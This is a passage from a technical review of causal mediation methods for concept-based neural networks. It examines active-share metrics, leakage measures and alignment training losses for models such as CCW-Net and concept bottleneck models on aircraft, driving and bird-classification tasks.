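Loh and colleagues also repeated the analysis for all six orders of the mediators. The estimate for hyperarousal stayed between −0.33 and −0.30, but the estimate for re-experiencing, which includes flashbacks, ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. The sign of the re-experiencing estimate therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of order, although all of its 95% intervals included zero.

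## Turning effects into percentages and reading them

Effects in units of the action are hard to compare between policies. A change of 0.3 in a pitch command is not equivalent to a change of 0.3 in steering, and a bird classifier has no commands at all. Rountree and colleagues therefore convert effects into shares:

- Effect share of slot j: ρ_j = ‖IE_j‖ / Σ_k ‖IE_k‖
- Active share: the sum of ρ_j over all slots whose concepts are active
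- Inactive share: the sum of ρ_j over all other slots, or 1 minus the active share

Here ‖IE_j‖ is the magnitude of slot j's effect. If four slots have effects of magnitude 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the first two are active, the active share is 80%. Rountree and colleagues hold that inactive concepts should have no effect, so a faithful policy should have an active share close to 100%.

Epidemiologists use a similar percentage, the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 studies, 65 of which reported this percentage. Rijnhart and colleagues warn that it can fall below 0% or exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. It is also unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, and it can be large even when the effects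 are too small to matter.

There are two common ways to deal with opposite signs. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign. The psychologist David MacKinnon recommends absolute percentages, according to *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*. Rountree and colleagues' shares resemble these percentages and always lie between 0% and 100%, so readers can no longer tell from an impossible value that effects are cancelling out.

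### What the magnitudes hide

Suppose one slot changes pitch and roll by (3, 0) and another changes them by (−2, 0). The magnitudes are 3 and 2, so the shares are 60% and 40%, but the total change is only (1, 0). The first slot alone would move the aircraft three times as far as it actually moves, and the second cancels most of that. Very different pairs of effects can have the same shares:

| First slot | Second slot | Total | Shares | Size of total ÷ sum of sizes |
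| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 60%, 40% | 1.00 |
| (3, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 60%, 40% | 0.20 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | 60%, 40% | 0.72 |
| (0.003, 0) | (0.002, 0) | (0.005, 0) | 60%, 40% | 1.00 |

The ratio in the last column is an easy way to detect cancellation. It doesn't show that the effects in the last row are negligible, so an analyst should also report the effects in units of the action.

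Effects can also cancel across inputs. For the aircraft and CarRacing, Rountree and colleagues average a slot's effect over all inputs before taking its magnitude. A slot that raises the pitch command on half of the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half therefore gets an effect of 0.

The denominator also leaves out the interaction residual, which is the difference between real inputs and hybrids. If the active slots contribute 0.19, the inactive slots 0.01 and the residual 0.80, all in the same direction, the active share is 95%, even though the active slots account for only 19% of the total effect. Rountree and colleagues do not give the size of the residual in their tables.

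### Results on three tasks

Rountree and colleagues trained each model ten times with different random seeds. They used 500,000 samples for the aircraft, 15,102 samples from 20 episodes for CarRacing, and 11,788 photographs for the birds. The table shows averages over the ten networks, with 95% intervals for the active share. The last column is the number of active concepts divided by the number of slots, which is the active share expected if every slot had an equal effect.

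| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Active share | Even spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 95.7% and 99.3% | 94.5% ± 2.2 | 50% |
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 91.2% and 98.2% | 50.0% ± 6.2 | 50% |
| Aircraft | iVAE | 52.5% and 49.1% | 47.6% ± 2.4 | 50% |
| CarRacing | CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8% ± 2.5 | 33% |
| CarRacing | CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% ± 1.6 | 33% |
| Birds | CCW-Net | 99.6% | 91.3% ± 0.3 | 6% |
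| Birds | Concept bottleneck model | 97.7% | 41.6% ± 0.6 | 6% |

For the aircraft, the two accuracies are for lead or lag pursuit and for climb or dive. The concept bottleneck model follows the design introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). It predicts a score for each concept and then predicts the species from those scores.

Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture, since without the special training losses its active share is still 88.1% on the aircraft and 87.5% on CarRacing. CW-Net's concept accuracy is only a few points lower than CCW-Net's on both tasks, so concept accuracy predicts the active share poorly.

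### What lies behind the averages

CW-Net's result for the aircraft is 50.0%, but its four slots do not have equal effects. Its "lead pursuit" slot accounts for 30.5% of the effect when the aircraft is in lead pursuit and climbing, and 31.5% when it is in lag pursuit and climbing. The slot's share is therefore almost the same whether or not its concept is active. In CCW-Net, the same slot's share falls from 62.8% when the concept is active to 4.3% when it is not.

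If the four label combinations are equally common, any policy whose slot effects do not depend on the labels averages 50% on this task. If the slots' effects are a (lead), b (lag), c (climb) and d (dive), the active effects in the four combinations are a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d, which always average half of a + b + c + d. Comparing each slot's share when active with its share when inactive is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

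The intervals describe the average across many trained networks, so a single network may fall outside them. CCW-Net's active share is fairly stable across networks, but its division among the active slots varies widely. For an aircraft in lead pursuit and climbing, "lead pursuit" accounts for 62.8% ± 16.1, which with ten networks implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between networks. Finding out what one slot does in a particular aircraft therefore requires measuring that aircraft's network.

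CCW-Net's overall active share in CarRacing is 89.8%, an average that weights each label by its number of test inputs. The share is 98.1% on straight road, but only 74.5% in left turns and 75.8% in right turns, so nearly two thirds of the test inputs must be straight road. Weighting the three labels equally would lower the overall figure to about 83%.

The CarRacing result also depends on the number of values in each slot. Rountree and colleagues tested both networks with one number per slot, as in the main comparison, and with 16:

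| Numbers per slot | Model | Active share | Imitation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 0.0419 |
| 1 | CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| 16 | CCW-Net | 71.9% | 0.0031 |
| 16 | CW-Net | 43.3% | 0.0004 |

With 16 numbers per slot instead of one, CCW-Net imitates the driver much better, but its lead in active share shrinks from 57 points to 29. On the aircraft, the same change improves both measures. It raises the active share of a wider version of CCW-Net from 69.9% to 97.3% and reduces its imitation error to less than a third. The trade-off between accuracy and active share therefore depends on the task.

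### Disentanglement scores

A representation is disentangled if each of its parts, or slots, captures a single underlying concept. Researchers often measure this with three scores between 0 and 1. Disentanglement is high if each slot encodes at most one concept, completeness is high if each concept is captured by a single slot, and informativeness is high if a separate model can predict the concepts from the slots.

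iVAE, a method for learning disentangled representations, scores 1.000, 0.891 and 1.000 on the aircraft task, yet its active share is only 47.6%. Rountree and colleagues conclude that disentanglement and causal alignment are different properties. However, iVAE's slots also identify the active concept no better than chance. The information is in the network, as the informativeness score shows, but not in a form that matches the labels. A low active share is unsurprising in such a network.

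CW-Net is a better test because it does identify the concepts. On the aircraft, CW-Net and CCW-Net have nearly equal disentanglement scores (0.998 and 0.999) and the same completeness score (0.719), but their active shares are 50.0% and 94.5%. On CarRacing, their disentanglement scores differ widely, at 0.078 for CW-Net and 0.863 for CCW-Net. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a high active share, although a low score may be a warning.

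### The percentages measure different things

The published formulas imply that the active share has a different meaning on each task.

| Task | Effect of an active slot | Effect of an inactive slot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | How far it moves the action when a concept outside its own pair changes | The same |
| CarRacing | How far the two slots in the swapped pair move the action together | How far it moves the action when the other two concepts are swapped |
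| Birds | How much the output changes when the slot is set to "absent" | The same |

For the aircraft, the estimator never scores a slot on a change in its own label. It scores "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit" when "climb" changes to "dive", and it scores "climb" and "dive" when "lead pursuit" changes to "lag pursuit". The percentage therefore leaves out the effect of the "climb"/"dive" pair on a change from climbing to diving, which is probably what a pilot would ask about.

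In an invented example, an aircraft is climbing in lead pursuit. The "climb" and "dive" slots produce most of the change from climbing to diving in policy A, but the "lead pursuit" slot produces most of it in policy B.

| Effect | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climb to dive: "climb"/"dive" pair (not scored) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Climb to dive: "lead pursuit" (active) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Climb to dive: "lag pursuit" (inactive) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
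| Lead to lag: "lead"/"lag" pair (not scored) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lead to lag: "climb" (active) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lead to lag: "dive" (inactive) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Active share | 75% | 97% |

Policy B has the higher active share even though the wrong slot controls the dive. In an ideal policy, where each slot moved the action only when its own label changed, all the scored effects would be zero and the share would be undefined.

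The aircraft result is therefore good evidence for the narrower claim that, when some other concept changes, CCW-Net's inactive slots move the action much less than its active ones do. CW-Net's inactive slots move it about as much as its active ones. Testing whether each concept controls its own manoeuvre would require the effects of the swapped pairs. The estimator already computes these, so researchers could report them without further computation.

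In CarRacing, only one concept is active at a time, so the active slot is part of the swapped pair in every comparison. The estimator therefore gives it the average effect of the pair, which includes the effect of its partner. Suppose a policy controls only the throttle and depends only on the "straight" slot, with full throttle on straight road and half throttle in bends. When a left turn is compared with straight road, the pair of "left" and "straight" produces the whole difference in throttle. When it is compared with a right turn, the throttle is the same and no slot has an effect. The active share for "left" is then 100%, although the "left" slot has no effect on the policy.

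The pair's double credit also raises the baseline for the active share. Suppose each of the three slots moves the action by 1 in the same direction in every comparison. The active slot gets credit for the pair's effect of 2 and each inactive slot gets credit for 1, so the active share is 2/4, or 50%, rather than 33%. β-TCVAE, another disentanglement method, has an active share of 51.7% ± 8.8 on CarRacing with 16 numbers per slot, although it identifies the concepts no better than chance.

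An active share of exactly one third can also arise when, in each comparison, the pair and the remaining slot move the action by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the amounts are 2 in one comparison and 4 in the other, the active slot is credited with their average, 3, and the inactive slots with 2 and 4. The active share is then 3/(3 + 2 + 4), or one third, and any other amounts would give the same share.

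CW-Net's results fit this pattern. Its active shares for the three labels are 33.2%, 32.9% and 33.1%, with intervals of at most ± 2.1 points, while the intervals for single inactive slots range from ± 6.5 to ± 11.0 points. If the effect were spread over the slots at random, the active share should vary about as much as the others. Large effects that nearly cancel would explain why it varies less, but only the signed effects could confirm this.

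**Birds.** Setting a slot to "absent" removes its current contribution. An inactive slot is already close to the "absent" value, so the test mainly measures its remaining activity. CCW-Net's squash function shrinks small values further, which probably helps its result on this test. The test can't measure the effect of activating an inactive concept.

### Reading the bird results

According to Rountree and colleagues, an average of about 7 of the 112 attributes are active in a photograph, so active concepts would carry about 6% of the effect if it were spread evenly. In the concept bottleneck model they carry 41.6%, almost seven times as much. An active concept carries about 5.9% of the effect on average and an inactive one about 0.6%. The inactive concepts together still carry more than half of the effect because there are about 105 of them.

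Because few concepts are active, the concept accuracies also look better than they are. A model that predicted every attribute to be absent would be right about 94% of the time. The concept bottleneck model's 97.7% accuracy amounts to about 2.6 errors per photograph, compared with 0.4 for CCW-Net. Some of the effect of "inactive" concepts may therefore come from concepts that the model wrongly predicts to be present.

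Rountree and colleagues say this comparison isolates the architecture, because they trained neither model with the alignment losses. But they gave the concept loss a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues chose the lower weight for birds, and they say that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the model's predictions. The weights are not directly comparable if the two losses have different scales, but training both models with several weights would show how much of the gap is due to the difference in weights.

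Every photograph of a species has the same labels, which limits what a high active share can mean. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that recognises the species can get every label right without detecting the attributes. "Has yellow belly" can therefore count as active, and carry part of the effect, in a photograph where the belly is hidden. The backbone's training data also included about 80% of the test photographs, so the concept accuracies probably overstate how well the models would do on new photographs.

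### When an absent concept is a good reason

An effect from an inactive concept is not necessarily a fault. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that image classifiers use the absence of features as evidence, especially to distinguish similar classes. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of features typical of a Sussex spaniel. They also point out that explanation methods that keep only an effect's magnitude hide whether a feature supports or suppresses a prediction.

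The test on birds can miss this kind of reasoning. Suppose a species has the score Y = m₁ − 5m₂, where m₁ is "yellow belly" and m₂ is "crest". For a bird with a yellow belly and no crest, setting "yellow belly" to absent changes the score by 1 and setting "crest" to absent changes it by 0, so the active share is 100%. But switching "crest" on would lower the score by 5, so the absence of a crest matters more to the prediction than the yellow belly does.

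Other designs represent an absent concept with a nonzero value, so setting a concept to zero would not make it absent. In LF-CBM, an earlier concept bottleneck model, an absent concept has a negative score and can add to the evidence for a species. *VLG-CBM* (2024) reports that 23.10% of the top five contributions to LF-CBM's bird predictions came from absent concepts, compared with 0.56% for its own model. An accurate display for LF-CBM would have to list reasons such as "no crest", and LF-CBM's inactive share would partly measure how often it uses such reasons.

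A concept's absence adds less information when concepts are mutually exclusive. If an aircraft is always either climbing or diving, "not climbing" means the same as "diving". A policy could still use the "climb" slot to detect a dive, but a display that showed only the active concept would then wrongly show "dive" as the cause.

### Is CW-Net causally faithful?

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the network's decisions use only the concept layer. Kenny says in the MIT News article that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

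A low active share is consistent with the claim about the concept layer, because a bottleneck does not determine how the effect is divided among its slots. But it weakens the inference from the architecture that the displayed concept explains the action. On CarRacing, when a left turn changes to a right turn, CW-Net's "straight" slot moves the action about as far as the "left" and "right" slots do together. A driver who saw only the active concept would miss a large part of what determined the steering.

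The results are weaker evidence against Tomov's statement that a concept triggers the robotaxi's braking. Rountree and colleagues used CW-Net's architecture but trained it on an aircraft simulator and a driving game, with three or four mutually exclusive concepts. The robotaxi's planner ranks whole trajectories and uses different concepts. The aircraft percentage also excludes a slot's effect when its own label changes, which is what matters for whether "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car brake.

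Another reason for caution is that Kenny and colleagues' robotaxi version chose the same trajectory as the original planner 94–95% of the time, even though its concept accuracy averaged 54%. The concept scores may therefore carry information that their labels do not describe, although the planner might also tolerate many errors in its concepts. In one road test, the researchers used a variant whose concepts ran in parallel with the planner and did not influence it, so the concept layer's guarantee did not apply.

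## Testing whether a concept representation carries its own concept

Leakage arises because training rewards the encoder both for matching the labels and for helping the head produce the right action. Once a slot matches its label, the encoder can add any other information the head can use to that slot. A bottleneck makes this more likely, since the information has no other way to reach the action.

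Suppose a car should brake with force y = 1 + 5c + 3s, where c is 1 in a left turn and s is 1 at high speed, and all four combinations are equally common. The car's only slot is meant to hold the probability of "left turn", but the encoder computes it as m = 0.1 + 0.5c + 0.3s. The head then outputs a braking force of 10m.

| | Low speed | High speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road | Slot 0.1, force 1 | Slot 0.4, force 4 |
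| Left turn | Slot 0.6, force 6 | Slot 0.9, force 9 |

If values above 0.5 count as a left turn, the "left turn" slot is correct on every input. The direct effect is zero because the head reads only the slot. But when the car speeds up during a left turn, the force rises from 6 to 9, and the whole increase passes through the slot although the turn has not changed.

### Adding a concept that means nothing

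One way to test for this is to add a placebo, a slot for a meaningless concept, and measure its effect. The placebo slot that carried 98.2% of the effect in the aircraft policy came from such a test. Rountree and colleagues ran it with 64 units per hidden layer in the encoder, once with and once without their causal alignment losses.

| | Without alignment losses | With alignment losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
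| Placebo's share of the effect | 98.2% ± 2.9 | 28.2% ± 9.8 |
| Active concepts' share | 0.9% ± 1.8 | 67.0% ± 10.8 |
| Accuracy, lead or lag pursuit | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, climb or dive | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Disentanglement score | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The accuracy of the real concepts is nearly the same in both versions and in the network without a placebo. Neither accuracy nor the disentanglement score indicates how the placebo affects the network.

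The alignment losses reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a wider encoder with 256 units per layer, the placebo still carried 36.2% (± 11.4) with the losses, where an even spread over five slots would give 20%. On CarRacing it carried 34.6% (± 6.8), where an even spread over four slots would give 25%. Rountree and colleagues report no placebo result for CarRacing without the losses, so it is unclear how much the losses helped there.

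The placebo's 98.2% does not count towards the active share, so its label must have been "absent" on nearly all scored inputs. Training therefore pushed the slot's length towards zero, even though the slot accounted for most of the measured effect. A short vector can still matter because the head multiplies it by learned weights. A slot of length 0.01 with a weight of 100 contributes as much as a slot of length 1 with a weight of 1.

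The estimator does not score the "climb"/"dive" pair in the comparison that gives 98.2%, so this figure does not mean that the placebo produced nearly all of the difference between a climb and a dive. If the real slots responded only to their own labels, even a tiny placebo effect would have a share near 100%. Comparing the placebo's effect with the swapped pair's, both in units of the action, would show how serious the failure is.

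A placebo with no effect would not show that the other slots are free of extra information either. The encoder might have put that information into "climb", where this test cannot detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a related test that uses real concepts. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task, from weakest to strongest. One classifier then predicts the task from the true labels of the first few concepts, and another predicts it from the network's values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, those values contain information that the labels do not.

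### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory gives leakage a more exact definition. The entropy H(y) measures uncertainty about y in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 2 for four equally likely values. The mutual information I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b) is the number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. With m_i for the value of slot i, c_i for its true label and y for the correct output, they are:

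- Task leakage: I(m_i; y) > I(c_i; y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(m_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), for another concept j

In the car example, y has four equally likely values, so H(y) is 2 bits. The true "left turn" label provides 1 of these bits and the "left turn" slot provides both, so the task leakage is 1 bit. If "high speed" is also a labelled concept, there is inter-concept leakage too, because the "left turn" slot completely reveals the speed even though the two labels are independent.

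Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn these definitions into scores between 0 and 1, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL):

- CTL_i = max(0, [I(m_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))
- ICL_ij = max(0, I(m_i; m_j) / √(H(m_i)H(m_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

The car's CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If a second slot holds the correct "high speed" label, the ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0, or about 0.71. Before calculating the CTL for a continuous action, an analyst should group the action's values into ranges, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be zero or negative.

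The CTL looks at one slot at a time and can therefore miss information that only a combination of slots reveals. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the slots m together reveal about the output beyond all the true labels c:

I(y; m | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | m, c)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict y from the labels and another to predict y from the labels and the slot values, then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. For the car, the labels leave 1 bit of uncertainty about y and the slot removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

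Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, 50 or 200 concepts, and 500 to 10,000 cases. The estimate fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true leakage cannot be negative. In concept bottleneck models trained on artificial data, the estimate fell as the weight on the concept loss rose. Without tests on real data, the measure is safer for comparing versions of a policy than for stating how many bits a policy leaks.

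Concepts that a network detects poorly may deserve the closest attention. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) found that such concepts had more task leakage in a classifier of illustrated news articles. The two kinds of leakage also tended to occur together.

None of these measures shows whether the head uses the leaked information, a weakness they share with the probing classifiers from early work on language models. Low leakage is also no evidence that the concepts affect the output. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Its scores were so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

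### Writing in the true concept values

An analyst can test what the head uses by overwriting the slots with the true concept values. If the head depends on the concepts alone, the output should improve or stay the same. Parisini and colleagues overwrite every slot and calculate an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the network's own head on them. The new head's accuracy shows how well a head can do with the true concepts, so an incomplete concept set does not count against the network.

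In one experiment, two networks classified images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both identified every concept and every class correctly, but the first had an intervention score of 0.000 and the second 0.674. When given perfect concepts, the second network's head was 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on perfect concepts. The networks' training differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Across eight experimental settings, the CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the ICL's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86.

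According to Parisini and colleagues, a poor result in this test always indicates leakage, but a good result does not rule it out. The first half of that is too strong for slots with unusual scales, as four invented policies for the braking task show:

- Policy A is the original car.
- Policy B has the same slot, but its head only checks whether the value is above 0.5. It brakes at 7.5 if so and at 2.5 otherwise.
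- Policy C has a "left turn" slot that holds only the speed (m = s), and its head brakes at 3.5 + 3m.
- Policy D has a slot that holds only the turn, as 0.3 or 0.7, and its head brakes at 12.5m − 1.25.

The errors in the table are average distances from the correct force. For the last column, the analyst overwrites the slot with its value from an input with the same "left turn" label but the other speed.

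| Policy | Concept accuracy | CTL | I(y; m given c) | Error before and after writing in the true value | Change in force after a swap within the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0, then 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 100% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.5, then 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 2.5, then 1.5 | 3 |
| D | 100% | 0 | 0 bits | 1.5, then 3.75 | 0 |

Policy B leaks but does not use the leaked information. Policy C has a CTL of 0 because it happens to encode as many bits about speed as it omits about the turn. Setting its slot to the true value reduces its error, although the slot contains nothing about turns. Policy D has no leakage, but the intervention makes it perform worse because its head has never processed a 0 or a 1. Setting the slot to its average value for each label, 0.3 or 0.7, avoids that false alarm.

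The swap within the label gives the right answer for all four policies. It holds the label fixed, so any change in the action must come from something else in the slot. As in any swap between inputs, the two inputs should otherwise be similar.

The true-value test is less informative for slots that hold vectors. Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models, which have two vectors per concept, may respond better to interventions when they have more leakage.

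### Is leakage always a defect?

Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as a defect that can make a network unsafe to use. They describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the "grade" slot encodes information about the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information. As evidence, they report that leakage is associated with worse performance under interventions, even among networks with equal accuracy.

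Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept sets are usually incomplete, and that a network without leakage then can't be accurate. On this view, some leakage is benign. Suppose each slot has one part that an intervention changes, C̄_i, and a residual part that it leaves alone, R_i. If R stands for all the residual parts and x for the input, leakage is benign under two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), so the residual parts hold what the input reveals about the output beyond the concepts.
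- Localization: I(y; C̄_i | R_i, other slots) ≈ I(y; c_i | other labels), so the changeable part holds what its own concept reveals.

The original car fails the first condition because overwriting its single number also erases the speed. If its slot held two numbers, c and s, and an intervention changed only c, both conditions would hold. A person could then correct "left turn" and the car would still brake correctly for its speed.

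The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A network with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a network with almost no leakage. The first network's training included a loss for errors made when all the concepts have their true values, and correcting its concepts improved its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two networks' final layers. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. The average was 4.45 for two low-leakage networks with different random seeds, and 2.01 when the first network was trained without the additional loss.

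This is weaker evidence about slots than it may seem. The 500 unlabelled values are a bypass, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage but which is a direct effect in mediation analysis. The experiment shows that interventions can work despite a bypass, but it does not show that speed hidden in a "left turn" slot is harmless. It is also hard to judge the combined influence of 500 other weights from the five largest, and a gain of almost 26 points suggests that this influence is considerable.

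Concept embedding models are a better test because their leaked information is inside the slots. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and the network computes both from the input. An intervention selects one of these vectors, so the leaked information remains. On the incomplete bird task, these models responded to corrections at least about as well as the low-leakage network. But when trained without random interventions, they no longer benefited from corrections.

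Networks whose slots held a single number did worse. On a task that used only 9 of 85 animal attributes, they started out more accurate than the low-leakage network but lost accuracy when corrections overwrote the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make interventions much less effective when conditions change and may help a network learn misleading shortcuts.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

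Both sides had mostly judged networks by what happens after a person corrects every concept, but in practice people are more likely to correct only a few. Suppose a car's braking force is 5 times the value in its "obstacle" slot plus 5 times the value in its "wet road" slot, and the correct force for an obstacle on a dry road is 5. When the obstacle is half hidden, the slots hold 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. These errors cancel, and the force is still 5. If a person corrects only "obstacle" to 1, the force rises to 7, which is too high. Correcting "wet road" to 0 as well brings it back to 5.

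Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), who come from both sides of the dispute, studied this problem together in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the expected loss after the correction minus the expected loss before it. In the example, correcting either slot alone is harmful, but correcting both is not.

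They also prove that sufficiency and localization do not prevent such harm. In their construction, a concept slot is wrong with probability p. Localization holds exactly, and sufficiency fails only by the entropy of an event with probability p, which is 0.08 bits if p is 1%. Correcting the slot still raises the expected squared error, and the increase can be arbitrarily large. The harm is bounded for a policy with commands between −1 and 1, because the squared error of a single command cannot exceed 4.

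Their main experiment used 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes. For each trained network, they tried 512 random orders of correction and checked whether the loss ever rose above its starting value.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Orders with a harmful step on the way | Average of the worst partial harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espinosa Zarlenga's loss for fully corrected concepts | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
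| The same, plus a penalty on each correction that raises the loss | Not the target of the penalty | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

Without either loss, the harm after all corrections was 0.0198. In a separate experiment on artificial data, also with neither loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. The 91.2% may overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly, and the worst increases were small on average. Task accuracy on the bird data was about 78% under all three kinds of training.

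This result matters for mediation analysis because measuring one slot's effect is a partial intervention. In the car with the half-hidden obstacle, changing only the "obstacle" slot disturbs a cancellation that the head depends on. The measured effect is correct for that intervention, but it poorly predicts what the car would do if it detected the obstacle properly, because the "wet road" slot would then probably change too.

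### When an effect through a slot is the concept's effect

Both positions in the dispute over whether leakage is acceptable imply that an effect through a slot is not necessarily an effect of the slot's concept. When the original car goes from a straight road at low speed to a left turn at high speed, the braking force rises by 8, all of it through the "left turn" slot. Changing only the turn raises the force by 5, and changing only the speed raises it by 3. The analyst can report 8 as the effect through the slot, but only 5 as the effect of the left turn.

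Separating the concept from the other property requires edited or simulated pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and pairs that have the same label but differ in something else. If the concept and the other property interact, the analyst must also choose a rule for assigning credit, as with several slots.

The answer also depends on how the analyst defines the concept. For example, the direction of CCW-Net's "climb" vector may encode how steep the climb is. With yes-or-no labels, the formulas count any useful information about steepness as leakage, although a pilot would probably consider it part of the climb. If the label is the climb rate, that information no longer counts as leakage, but information about the other aircraft's position still does, unless it can be inferred from the climb rate.

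## Training a policy so that its labelled concepts drive its actions

A slot's measured effects can also serve as training losses, because each is a difference between two outputs of the head, which gradient descent can make larger or smaller. Before CCW-Net, Herlau and Larsen maximized an indirect effect during training, with an event in the environment as the mediator. CCW-Net instead uses slots inside a network as mediators.

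### Four losses

Rountree and colleagues build their losses from three changes in the head's output h. M is the slots' actual values, 0 is all slots set to zero, and Ŷ is the normal action h(M).

- Δ⁰ = Ŷ − h(0), the change when all slots switch on from zero
- Δ⁰_j = h(only slot j on) − h(0), the change when slot j alone switches on
- Δᶜᶠ_j = h(M with a new value in slot j) − Ŷ, where the new value is a draw from the flow model for the flipped label

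With Y for the expert's action, the losses for one training input are:

- Necessity: Σ ‖Δᶜᶠ_j‖², summed over the inactive concepts
- Sufficiency: ‖h(0) + Σ Δ⁰_j − Y‖², with the sum over the active concepts
- Independence: ‖Δ⁰ − Σ Δ⁰_j‖², with the sum over all concepts
- Presence: Σ max(0, β‖Δ⁰‖ − ‖Δ⁰_j‖)², summed over the active concepts

The threshold β is 1 divided by the number of active concepts. The labels in the dataset, not the network's own predictions, determine which concepts are active.

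Each of the four losses, used alone, permits a different failure. Suppose an aircraft is climbing in lead pursuit, the expert's pitch command is 0.6, and h(0) is 0.

| Loss | What it penalizes | A policy that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Switching on an inactive concept changes the action | "Lead pursuit" contributes 0.6 and "climb" nothing |
| Sufficiency | The active slots' separate contributions don't add up to the expert's action | The same, and switching on "dive" would also change the action |
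| Independence | The separate contributions don't add up to the joint effect | The inactive "dive" slot contributes the whole 0.6 |
| Presence | An active slot contributes less than an equal share | "Lead pursuit" contributes 0.9 and "climb" −0.3 |

The presence loss can also penalize a reasonable policy. If "lead pursuit" contributes 0.4 and "climb" 0.2, "climb" falls short of its equal share of 0.3, although nothing is wrong with one concept mattering more than another.

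Even together, the losses do not rule out leakage, because they constrain which slots affect the action but not which information within a slot affects it.

### A conflict within the necessity loss

Mutually exclusive concepts can prevent the necessity loss from reaching zero. Suppose "climb" and "dive" each have a slot that is 0 or 1, the two manoeuvres are equally common, and the right pitch commands are +1 and −1. During a climb, the loss switches on "dive" and penalizes any departure from +1. During a dive, it switches on "climb" and penalizes any departure from −1. The head receives the same slot values, (1, 1), in both cases, so its output can't match both commands. The best it can do is output 0, which leaves a loss of 1.

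The network can lower this loss by weakening its normal actions. If it outputs +p and −p instead, the necessity loss is p² and the squared imitation error is (1 − p)². CCW-Net weights the necessity loss by 0.1 and the imitation loss by 1. With only these two losses, the weighted sum is lowest when p is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the aircraft would climb and dive about 9% too gently.

In the experiments, the alignment losses did not noticeably raise CCW-Net's imitation error. The conflict may be weak at this loss weight, or the head may respond differently to drawn values than to natural ones. In the second case, a low necessity loss would be less informative than it looks.

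### Three training phases

Rountree and colleagues introduce the alignment losses only after the slots have acquired some meaning:

1. **Warmup.** For 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, the encoder and head learn to imitate the expert and to match the concept labels.
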